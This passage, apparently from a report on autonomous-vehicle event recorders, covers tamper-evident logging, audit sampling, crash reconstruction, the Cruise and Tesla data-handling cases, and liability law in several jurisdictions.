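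According to NHTSA, the US rule requires an event data recorder (EDR) to keep working during and after standard front and side crash tests, which don't include fire or deep water. *Survivability of Event Data Recorder Data in Exposure to High Temperature, Submersion* (Tsoi, Hinch and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of 27 recorders from 2011 and 2012 models under harsher conditions. Some went into ovens at up to 200°C, some under three metres of fresh or salt water, and some under a load of 2,500 pounds for five minutes. The researchers could download the data from all 27. But above 200°C components began to come unsoldered, and heavier loads from the side damaged the insides so badly that the download failed.

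A burning car can reach 800°C or more, so whether a recorder survives a fire like the one in Spring, Texas, depends largely on how close it is to the flames. The UN working group on recorders agreed wording on power and communication failures in February 2026 but left fire-resistant storage unresolved, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). Airliners carry recorders that can withstand an hour at 1,100°C, but these are much heavier and more expensive than car recorders.

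A cheaper protection is to send a copy elsewhere by radio. For the excavator, a 10-megabit-per-second link would take a minute to send the 75 megabytes of video from one near miss, but an hour and 40 minutes to send the 7.5 gigabytes of unprocessed images from a serious event. The recorder should therefore send commands and sensor readings first, then video, then unprocessed images. It should keep each file until the receiver confirms that the whole file has arrived.

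Using the machine after an accident can also destroy data that survived it. If the bucket brushes someone without setting off a trigger and the crew carries on working, new video replaces the old within 12 hours. Even switching on a damaged computer to look at its files can overwrite some of them. An investigator should first make a forensic copy, which duplicates everything on the drive, including deleted files not yet overwritten, and work only from that copy.

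### A hash chain with three entries

Suppose the excavator hits a pipe layer, and a manager later changes the entry "person detected" to "nobody detected". A hash chain can expose the change. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short number, called a fingerprint here. Each fingerprint in the chain depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it. In symbols, where e is an entry and h a fingerprint,

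hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ).

A toy version gives each possible entry a code. It computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the new entry's code, and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Code | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software starts a swing | 412 | 0 × 7 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. Person detected | 275 | 412 × 7 + 275 = 3,159 | 159 |
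| 3. Software commands a stop | 630 | 159 × 7 + 630 = 1,743 | 743 |

If "nobody detected" has the code 276, the manager's change turns the second fingerprint into 160 and the third into 750, although nobody touched the third entry. If the manager deletes the second entry instead, the chain ends in 514. In either case, an auditor who knows the chain originally ended in 743 can tell that someone changed the file.

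The toy rule is easy to cheat, because a code of 1,275 for the second entry also gives 159. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

The chain can prove only that someone altered the record after the recorder wrote it. It cannot show that the entries are true or complete. If the software failed to detect the pipe layer and wrote "nobody detected" at the time, the fingerprints 412, 160 and 750 are valid. If the recorder never wrote a second entry, 412 and 514 are valid too.

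Even that proof fails if the company holds the only copy of the fingerprints. The manager can change the entry, recalculate everything after it, and hand over a consistent file that ends in 750. To detect the change, someone outside the company must already have the original fingerprint, 743.

### Signed timestamps and outside copies

The excavator can send its latest fingerprint to a timestamping service, which adds the time and a digital signature made with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signed timestamp proves that the data behind the fingerprint existed by that time, but not when the events happened, since the excavator's clock may have been wrong or someone may have invented the entries just before the timestamp.

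If the excavator sends a fingerprint of its log every minute, a forger has about a minute to change new entries before the next fingerprint goes out. A three-hour radio outage extends that to three hours, so the auditor needs to know about such gaps. The recorder can also sign its entries to show which machine wrote them. But a company that can extract the recorder's secret key can sign forgeries too, so the key should stay in a chip that never releases it.

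An outside party that holds only fingerprints can show that the company changed or lost a file but can't replace it, because nobody can turn a fingerprint back into video. A complete outside copy could replace the file, but it needs more storage and gives another organisation footage of people at work. The contractor could encrypt the copy and split the key between the site manager and a workers' representative, so that neither could open it alone.

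Some engineers propose a blockchain, which is a hash chain that many computers hold and extend under agreed rules. A blockchain helps if the manufacturer, the insurer and the site each run some of the computers, because no single company can then rewrite the chain unnoticed. If the manufacturer runs them all, it is little better than a hash chain on the manufacturer's own server. A blockchain also doesn't correct false entries or supply missing ones. Video is too bulky to store this way and would be hard to delete when the law requires it, so most designs would store only fingerprints. For an excavator, one timestamping service that the contractor doesn't control would usually protect the record just as well for much less money.

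### The Cruise crash

The recording survived intact in the best-known American case of withheld driving data. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cruise, an engineering firm it hired found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. An error in the software's map also contributed, because the map did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane.

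The inquiry report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator describes several versions of the video.

| Version | Shows the dragging? | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds, available within minutes | No | Police, on the night |
| 21 seconds, the same footage slowed down | No | Journalists |
| Cuts of 4 and 12 seconds | No | Apparently nobody outside Cruise |
| 45 seconds from nine cameras | Yes, in one of the nine pictures | Officials the next day, with connection problems in three meetings |

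Police could have impounded the car but let Cruise take it away in return for a copy of the 14-second clip. This gave the company sole control of the rest of the evidence for several hours. Cruise had the car back at its depot by 1:30 a.m. and started transferring the data. The full video was ready at 2:14, but the system notified staff only when everything else had finished uploading, at 6:28. At 3:45, an engineer had already worked out from remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and had told colleagues in a group chat.

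More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video. They discussed the dragging fully with the city's transport, police and fire departments but did not mention it to the other officials, whom they expected to watch the video and ask questions. In the call with NHTSA, the part of the video that showed the dragging did not play.

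Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day, along with a written report that left out the dragging. A follow-up report 10 days after the crash did not correct the omission, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the company had shown it only part of the accident. Cruise's staff disagreed, and a forensic review couldn't determine which version the department had seen. The company's database of accident photographs recorded who had opened it but not which pictures they had looked at. A custody record should list every file that someone shows or sends, with its fingerprint, the recipient and the time, and the recipient should keep a copy.

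Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish intent to mislead them. It interviewed none of the officials, and some witnesses became unavailable after Cruise laid off staff.

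In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's conclusion, though the charge concerned the written report and the inquiry had concentrated on the meetings. A three-year deferred prosecution agreement required Cruise to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year. Two months earlier, NHTSA had fined the company $1.5 million for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Prosecutors counted the inquiry, and Cruise's decision to publish it, in the company's favour.

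### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He bent down to look for his phone, went through an intersection at about 62 mph, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside the SUV.

The car's Autopilot computer combined its camera, sensor and other data from the crash into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. Within about three minutes, the computer had sent the file to Tesla and deleted its own copy, according to Electrek (2025), which reviewed the trial transcript. Tesla can use a snapshot to make a video showing what the car detected, processed and commanded, which would help answer several of an audit's questions.

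Benavides's family sued in 2021 and asked for the data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. It maintained this through two court hearings in 2024. The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them that August. After both sides inspected the computers on 30 October, Tesla produced more log data but still no snapshot.

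The plaintiffs' experts then found the whole file and evidence that Tesla had received it after the crash. One of them, a hacker known as greentheonly, found the file within minutes on a forensic copy, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. The car had marked its own copy for deletion but had not yet overwritten it.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file, trying to delete it and persuading the police not to ask for it. They wanted the judge to rule for them without a trial, or at least to treat the car as defective. Judge Beth Bloom refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), dated 14 April. She found that Tesla had been negligent but saw too little evidence that it had withheld or destroyed data on purpose. She also held that the delay had not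 damaged the plaintiffs' case, because they had all the data three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs of obtaining and analysing the file.

At the trial that July, an expert for the plaintiffs told the jury that Tesla had deleted data from the car (Bolado, 2025, *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*). Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety, according to The Spokesman-Review. Electrek calls it deception, which goes further than the judge did. An injured person can't use a file that the company has hidden or can't find, and an outsider usually can't tell which has happened. If an independent party had held a fingerprint of the upload, the plaintiffs could have proved in 2023 that the file existed.

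The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case eventually obtained all the data, and their case survived, because the police had kept the physical computer. In San Francisco, the police let the company take the car and its data in return for a short clip.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, 2025). Tesla argues that a pretrial agreement limits the total to $172 million, but the plaintiffs read it differently. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

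Tesla appealed the judgment. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that also filed a brief for Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

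### Who may read the data

In the US, the data in a light vehicle's EDR belong to its owner or lessee under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015. Anyone else generally needs consent or a court order, with a few exceptions, such as for federal safety investigations. Carmakers must also ensure that a tool for downloading the data is commercially available. However, the Act does not cover a snapshot on the manufacturer's server, and in the Key Largo crash the snapshot was much more informative than the car's recorder.

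According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN guidance for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) would require data from the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) to be readily available through an electronic interface that complies with a publicly available standard, wherever the manufacturer stores them. The vehicle's own display would also have to show when the ADS was switched on and off, although data-protection rules may restrict who can see the times. A police officer at the roadside could then find out, without first contacting the manufacturer, whether the software had been driving.

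Even with a standard interface for extracting the data, an auditor needs permission to read it and an explanation of what each field means. The plaintiffs in Benavides complained that Tesla had supplied some data in an unusable format, and they had to go to court for a glossary of its log entries. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group planned to submit further guidance in July 2026 on access and on what "readily accessible" means.

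### Crash reports to NHTSA

NHTSA can get crash information without a lawsuit, because since 2021 a Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies if the driving software was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, so switching it off just before impact does not avoid a report.

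| Result of the crash | Vehicle with an ADS | Vehicle with Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, usually including minor damage | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

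The reporting deadlines run from the day the company hears of the crash, even if only from a news story it has not checked. The order that applied to Cruise required a first report within one day. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully now faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions its software can handle, and the written narrative. NHTSA can refuse. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that the narrative can help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. The Cruise case supports that objection, because the company left the dragging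 out of its narrative, and the pedestrian or a witness would have noticed the omission if they could have read it.

The reports also don't include the recordings, although the form includes a question about whether data are available. No report is required for a near miss, and none was required when the car passed the school bus in Austin, because it hit nothing. The order covers only publicly accessible roads, so it doesn't apply to excavators and haul trucks on private sites.

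### Subpoenas and voluntary sharing

A subpoena or a request in a lawsuit can compel a company to hand over data it has, but the company does the searching. The requester has to know roughly what to ask for, which is hard when only the company knows what its machines record. In Benavides the plaintiffs waited about 17 months after their request and got the snapshot only because they had the car's computer. By then the crash was five and a half years old, and a robotaxi that fills its log in 62 days would have overwritten the space holding the relevant entries about 30 times.

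An injured person's lawyer should write to the company within days, before any lawsuit. The letter should name the vehicle and the time, and ask the company to keep the full event file, the record of what the vehicle uploaded, the remote agent's screen and the software version. It should also ask that nobody switch the machine on until both sides have a forensic copy. If a contractor in another country runs the remote desk, the lawyer should send it a separate letter, and an American subpoena may not reach it.

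Voluntary sharing is faster, but the company decides what to share. Journalists in San Francisco got a video within hours, but it stopped just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. The contractor buying the excavator has more bargaining power before it pays than an injured person has after an accident, so the purchase contract can require the manufacturer to publish the data format and to hand over a complete copy of the record within, say, 48 hours of any serious event.

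### Checking the records before an accident

Gregory Falco and colleagues argued in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021) that companies should find out whether their records are adequate before an accident happens. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the proposal, *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021), a company would assess the risks before putting an autonomous system to work, keep an audit trail that includes a black box, and follow local and national rules. They would also publish the black-box data and what people said in interviews after accidents, so that independent analysts and competitors could learn from them.

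Falco and colleagues did not ask governments to make this compulsory. They expected insurers, courts and customers to press for it, because all three need to know about risks or failures. But governments have done the most to advance the black box, through the EU's 2022 regulation and the draft UN rules on recorders. The Machinery Regulation will add logging duties for some non-road machines from January 2027. Publication has progressed much less. NHTSA publishes redacted crash reports, but not the recordings behind them.

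Nothing stops a site from commissioning its own audit. Since a hash chain can't reveal an entry that the recorder never wrote, the auditor needs an independent witness, and many building sites already have one in their security cameras. The procedure has five steps:

1. At the end of each shift, the excavator sends the final fingerprint of its log to the auditor.
2. The auditor later picks shifts at random and tells nobody in advance which ones.
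3. Someone who has not seen the log watches the camera footage and lists every stop, restart, person near the bucket and person climbing into the cab, with times.
4. The site hands over the log, and the auditor checks it against the fingerprint.
5. The auditor compares the two lists, after lining up the clocks with an event that appears in both.

The site sends the fingerprints of its logs before it learns which shifts the auditor has picked. Otherwise, someone could add the missing entries to those logs before fingerprinting them.

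### How many shifts to check

Suppose a fraction p of all shifts have at least one missing entry that the cameras would reveal. The chance that n randomly chosen shifts all look complete is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a probability C of finding at least one bad shift, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

| Share of shifts with a missing entry | Shifts needed for an 80% chance of finding one | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
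|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 80 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |

At 95 percent, dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answer. These figures suit a large fleet. If a small site worked only 200 shifts in a year and 10 of them had missing entries, checking 51 shifts would be enough, instead of 59, because each check leaves fewer shifts unchecked.

If a problem occurs in 5 percent of shifts but cameras reveal it in only 60 percent of those, an auditor would see it in about 3 percent of shifts. The auditor would then need to review 99 randomly chosen shifts, instead of 59, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. Cameras can also show that a person was present, but they can't confirm that the software detected that person.

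The contractor may prefer to state the rate per entry, such as one missing entry in 1,000. If entries go missing independently, the auditor has to check about 3,000 events, or 75 shifts with 40 visible events each. But missing entries often come in clusters, for example when a loose cable disconnects a sensor for a whole day. If they all fall in one shift out of 100, the auditor needs 299 shifts, however many events each contains. Checking a few events in many shifts is therefore better than checking every event in a few shifts.

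At four times normal speed, an eight-hour shift takes two hours to watch, so 59 shifts take one person about three weeks of work. Watching one random hour per shift is a good way to find a sensor that was dead all day. It saves no time if each bad shift has a single missing entry, because the auditor then needs to watch 478 separate hours, slightly more than the 472 hours in 59 full shifts.

If the auditor finds one bad shift among the 59, the true rate of bad shifts could be as high as about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The auditor should work out why the entry is missing before checking more shifts. If the cause is a loose cable, the auditor should have it repaired and search for other days with the same fault. If entries are missing mainly when someone was standing near the bucket, the auditor should stop relying on the log and find out who or what controls which entries the recorder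 writes.

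## Reconstructing an event and assigning responsibility

An investigator with a complete and trustworthy log still has to use it to reach a finding about a particular event. Suppose a driverless truck is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (67 mph) towards road works. Its software sends a request for help to a remote desk. A remote driver takes over and brakes, but the front corner of the truck hits and badly injures a worker setting out cones.

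Three records of the event survive. The truck kept a list of flags, timestamped to the second. The remote driver's desk kept a log timestamped to a tenth of a second, but did not save what the driver's screen showed. A site camera filmed the worker and the truck at ten frames a second. Only the camera footage shows the impact, because the contact was too light to trigger the event data recorder (EDR) or a collision flag.

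| Record | Time on its own clock | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 14:32:01 | Request sent to the desk |
| Truck | 14:32:07 | Automated driving system (ADS) deactivated |
| Desk | 14:32:02.4 | Request appears on the screen |
| Desk | 14:32:08.1 | Remote driver presses "take control" |
| Desk | 14:32:08.5 | Truck's confirmation arrives |
| Desk | 14:32:09.8 | Remote driver brakes |
| Camera | 14:32:06.5 | Worker steps over the line of cones |
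| Camera | 14:32:07.6 | Truck hits the worker |
| Camera | 14:32:10.0 | Truck's brake lights come on |

Taking these times at face value leads to the wrong conclusion that the ADS switched off at 07, the truck hit the worker at 07.6, and the remote driver was therefore in control.

### Thirty metres of doubt

If a clock is wrong by e seconds, a vehicle moving at v metres per second could be up to v × e metres from where the record seems to put it. At 30 metres per second, a one-second error means the vehicle could be up to 30 metres from that position.

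Suppose the ADS switched off at exactly 07.0. If the camera's clock was right, the truck hit the worker at 07.6, after travelling 18 metres under the remote driver's control. If the camera's clock was one second fast, the impact happened at 06.6, and the truck was 12 metres past the worker when the remote driver took over. Depending on the clock error, an investigator could use the same two entries to blame either the remote driver or the software.

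Timestamps from two clocks establish the order of events only if they differ by more than the sum of the clocks' possible errors. If each clock may be off by a second, the timestamps must differ by more than two seconds. A flag recorded only in whole seconds can add as much as another second of uncertainty.

### Aligning the clocks

When investigators copy the records, they should also measure each clock's error before anyone restarts the device or it corrects itself. A photograph of the camera's clock beside a phone that gets its time from the network is enough. But a cheap clock can easily drift by 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day, so a photograph taken three days after the accident leaves an uncertainty of about five seconds in the clock's error at the time of the accident.

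Finding an event that appears in two records is usually better. Here, the brake lights link the camera's record to the desk's. The remote driver braked at 09.8 on the desk's clock, and her commands had never taken more than 0.3 seconds to reach the truck that day, so the lights came on between 09.8 and 10.1. The camera shows the impact 2.4 seconds before the lights, give or take 0.1 seconds because of its frame rate. That puts the impact between 07.3 and 07.8 on the desk's clock.

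The handover happened between 08.1, when the remote driver pressed the button, and 08.5, when the confirmation arrived. The impact therefore came 0.3 to 1.2 seconds before the handover. The software was driving when the truck hit the worker, and the truck travelled another 9 to 36 metres before the remote driver took over.

A message can't arrive before it is sent, which gives a rough check on the truck's clock. The remote driver pressed the button at 08.1 on the desk's clock, but the truck logged the handover before 08.0 on its own, so the desk's clock must have been at least 0.1 seconds ahead. Applying the same reasoning to the truck's request puts the desk's clock at most 1.4 seconds ahead.

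The alignment assumes that the remote driver's command turned on the brake lights. If a separate emergency-braking system turned them on earlier, the calculation would be wrong. Investigators should look for a second shared event, such as the hazard lights coming on, before relying on the result.

### One timeline

The investigator can now align all the records to the desk's clock, identify the operator for each interval, and list what that operator could perceive and do.

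| Seconds after 14:32:00 | Event | Operator | What the operator could perceive and do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02.4 or just before | Truck asks for help and keeps its speed | Software | It had registered a problem ahead and could have slowed |
| 02.4 to 08.1 | Request waits on the screen | Software | The remote driver could take control, but nobody saved her picture |
| 06.2 to 06.7 | Worker steps over the cones | Software | No record of whether it detected him; too late to stop |
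| 07.3 to 07.8 | Impact | Software | Nothing could now prevent the impact |
| 08.1 to 08.5 | Handover | Software, then the remote driver | The remote driver gains the brakes and steering |
| 09.8 | Braking begins | Remote driver | Could only protect people further on |

A good finding separates what the records establish from what they leave open. Here they establish that the software was the operator at the impact and that the truck had not braked. They do not show whether the software detected the worker, whether he was visible on the remote driver's screen, or why she took 5.7 seconds to respond. She may have been studying a poor picture or looking at her phone. The records fit either explanation, so a finding needs other evidence to choose one.

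### Why "the system was off at impact" settles little

If the remote driver had instead taken control 0.6 seconds before the impact, with 18 metres left, the driver could not have stopped the truck. A company could still truthfully announce that its software had been off when the truck hit the worker.

A truck travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 30 metres per second, with firm braking of 4 metres per second squared, it needs 112.5 metres, which it covers in 3.75 seconds at full speed. The operator who had control up to 3.75 seconds before the impact was the last one able to stop in time.

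In the worked case, at least 4.9 seconds passed between the software's request and the impact, during which the truck covered at least 147 metres. If the software had started braking when it sent the request, the truck would have stopped at least 34 metres short of the worker. The remote driver would have had at most 1.7 seconds to understand the scene, take control and brake.

The worker stepped over the cones about a second before the impact, so no operator could have stopped for him at 30 metres per second. The danger came mainly from driving past people on foot at that speed while waiting for an answer. Responsibility also depends on whether the road contractor had put the cones and warning signs in the right places, which none of the three records is likely to show fully.

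"The system was on at impact" can mislead in the same way, for example when a person presses the accelerator while driver assistance is steering. The US order on crash reports avoids part of the problem by counting any system that was on in the 30 seconds before the crash. The European Commission's 2022 regulation would prohibit this handover because the truck was moving.

### Three views of responsibility

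The timeline establishes who or what was driving, but not whether anyone deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody does. People are normally responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its user could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either. If society uses such machines anyway, it has to accept that nobody will be fully responsible for some of the harm they cause.

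Suppose the truck's neural network failed to detect a man in an orange jacket standing among orange cones. No engineer wrote a rule to ignore him, and nobody could have predicted that the network would miss this particular worker. Matthias's argument is somewhat persuasive here, and would be more so if the truck kept learning on the road, because the network would then differ from the one the engineers tested.

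But the engineers could have known that the network would sometimes miss people. A drug company can't predict which patient will suffer a rare side effect, yet we still hold it responsible for testing the drug and warning about the risk. Matthias's argument also doesn't excuse the decision to let the truck keep its speed while it waited for help. No network had to learn when to slow down, since a person could have set a rule that the truck slows down whenever it asks for help.

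Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described a different problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A person can take the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

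The remote driver in the worked case fits the description well. Before anyone aligned the clocks, the records seemed to show that she hit the worker. Even if she had taken control 0.6 seconds earlier, blaming her for the impact would have ignored the five seconds in which she was not driving. A fair test is whether she had a usable view, working controls and enough time.

The same worry came up when Germany legislated for automated cars. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, complained that the bill shifted the remaining risks onto the driver to a high degree, according to a Bundestag document. *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen*, a position paper from the German motoring club ADAC, argued that people should answer only for their own culpable mistakes.

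Elish's idea is a warning, though, and can't show that an operator is innocent. The Tempe operator was convicted after failing to watch the road, and had a much better chance of preventing the collision than this remote driver did. If the remote driver spent 5.7 seconds reading a message on her phone, she did something wrong, even if a quick response would not have saved the worker.

The third view is that most gaps come from human choices that investigators can trace. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that nothing about the technology forces a gap, and that whether anyone remains responsible depends on how people decide to arrange responsibility. In the worked case, somebody decided that the truck would keep its speed, that the desk would not save its screen, and how many trucks each remote driver would cover. The company approved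 these choices before the truck left the depot.

This seems the most useful of the three views because it gives an investigator something to look for. Its practical weakness is that the evidence is in design documents, staffing plans and emails, which no vehicle recorder keeps, and each choice may look reasonable by itself. Even if investigators trace every choice, they may find only that a carefully tested neural network failed to detect one person. In that case it may be right to make the company pay without treating anyone there as a wrongdoer, as much of the law already does.

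### Germany

German law makes compensation largely independent of who was driving. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), the Road Traffic Act as amended to May 2026, requires the keeper of a vehicle to compensate anyone it injures in operation. The keeper is roughly whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense. The injured person does not have to prove fault, and the keeper avoids liability only if force majeure caused the accident.

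The worker could therefore claim from the haulage company without aligning any clocks. Control can still affect the amount, because the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries is normally capped at €5 million per event, but at €10 million if the use of an automated function caused the harm or the vehicle was operating autonomously. The strict liability rule does not cover people who were working in the operation of the vehicle, which would probably exclude a safety operator in the cab but not a road worker employed by somebody else.

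If there is a driver, they are also liable unless they can be shown not to have been at fault. A person who switches on an automated function still counts as the driver. They may look away from the road, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request or when circumstances make the need obvious. The outcome of a dispute over a late takeover can therefore depend on when the request was issued.

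The Act requires such cars to save their satellite position and the time whenever control changes between the driver and the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. The keeper must arrange for injured people to get these data if they need them for a claim. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the vehicle was involved in an accident that caused harm. If the vehicle did not register a slight contact, the data could be deleted after six months by mistake.

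The keeper of a vehicle that needs no driver must store a longer list of data: activation times, the software version, speed, acceleration, commands sent from outside, and the delay and bandwidth of the connection. These duties apply when a supervisor intervenes and in conflicts, including near misses, which the UN experts are still debating. In the worked case, this log would greatly help to establish the order of events. But the list includes neither camera images nor the people the software detected, so investigators might still not know whether the software ever detected the worker.

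Injured people can also request these data from the keeper. They generally lose their claim under the Act if they do not report the accident to the liable party within two months of learning about the damage and who is liable.

### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an approved vehicle drives itself. The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while the system is on. If the vehicle doesn't need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

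Under the Act, a vehicle is driving autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A remote employee who continuously watches a truck, ready to press the stop button, could therefore prevent it from counting as autonomous even if they never press the button. An investigator would need to know what that employee's job was, as well as which buttons they pressed.

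A separate law from 2018 makes the insurer pay for an accident caused by an automated vehicle that was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A one-second error in the timing would change what the worker has to prove. If the truck hit him before the handover, he could claim without proving that anyone was careless, but if it hit him afterwards, he would probably have to prove that the remote driver or her employer was at fault.

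The 2024 Act also makes it an offence for regulated companies to give false safety information or to withhold safety information in certain circumstances. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Much of this depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots before then.

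### California

Traffic tickets normally go to a driver, so California police found it hard to act against a car without one. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has allowed officers to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when an autonomous vehicle appears to have broken a traffic law.

Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, describe the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026. Companies must respond to notices from law enforcement, and the department can revoke a company's authorisation if its vehicles pose an unreasonable safety risk. The rules also allow heavy autonomous trucks in the state for the first time, but they already face political opposition and may face legal challenges.

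A notice requires much less proof than a lawsuit. An officer who saw the truck speed through the road works could issue a notice without any data from the truck. The notice would mainly be useful as a record, with a time and place, written by someone outside the company. It would not compensate the worker or establish who caused his injuries.

### The European Union

The EU's new product liability law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software as well as physical products. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A truck first sold in November 2026 falls outside it, even if it has an accident in 2028. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

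The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The worker could argue that a truck that keeps driving at 30 metres per second while it waits for help is defective by design. He would then not have to prove that the network failed to detect him or explain why it did.

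CMS, a law firm, reports that many respondents to the consultation on the law saw the burden of proof as an obstacle. Chambers' *Defective by Design* gives the usual reason, that manufacturers know far more about their products than injured people do. The directive deals with this through disclosure and presumptions.

If the worker presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help if a log is full of unexplained codes. The worker may have to disclose his own evidence if the manufacturer shows a need for it.

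A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

In technically complex cases, the court must also presume the defect or its effect if the worker shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, despite disclosure. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

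The worker's own fault can reduce what the manufacturer owes the worker, but the fault of a third party, such as a remote driver who worked for another company, can't. It is less clear whether a defect in the remote desk would count as a defect in the product. The directive covers digital services that a product needs to perform its functions, but a person's poor judgement at the desk may not be part of such a service.

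### How each system treats a missing record

A record may be missing because nobody had to make it, because somebody destroyed it, or because somebody is withholding it. The table shows how each legal system is likely to treat each case. Some entries depend on general rules of evidence as well as the laws above.

| System | Nobody had to make it | Somebody destroyed it | Somebody is withholding it |
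|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The keeper still has to pay; a claim against anyone else may fail | A court may accept the opponent's account of a document destroyed on purpose | Injured people can demand the listed data |
| Great Britain | The insurer pays if the claimant can show by other evidence that the vehicle was driving itself | A court may infer that the record was unfavourable | A court can order disclosure; withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime |
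| California's notices | The officer's observation may be enough | The same | The company must respond and may put its permit at risk |
| EU directive | The disclosure presumption does not apply; the one for difficult cases may | Unclear, since the evidence is no longer at the company's disposal | The court presumes a defect unless the company rebuts it |

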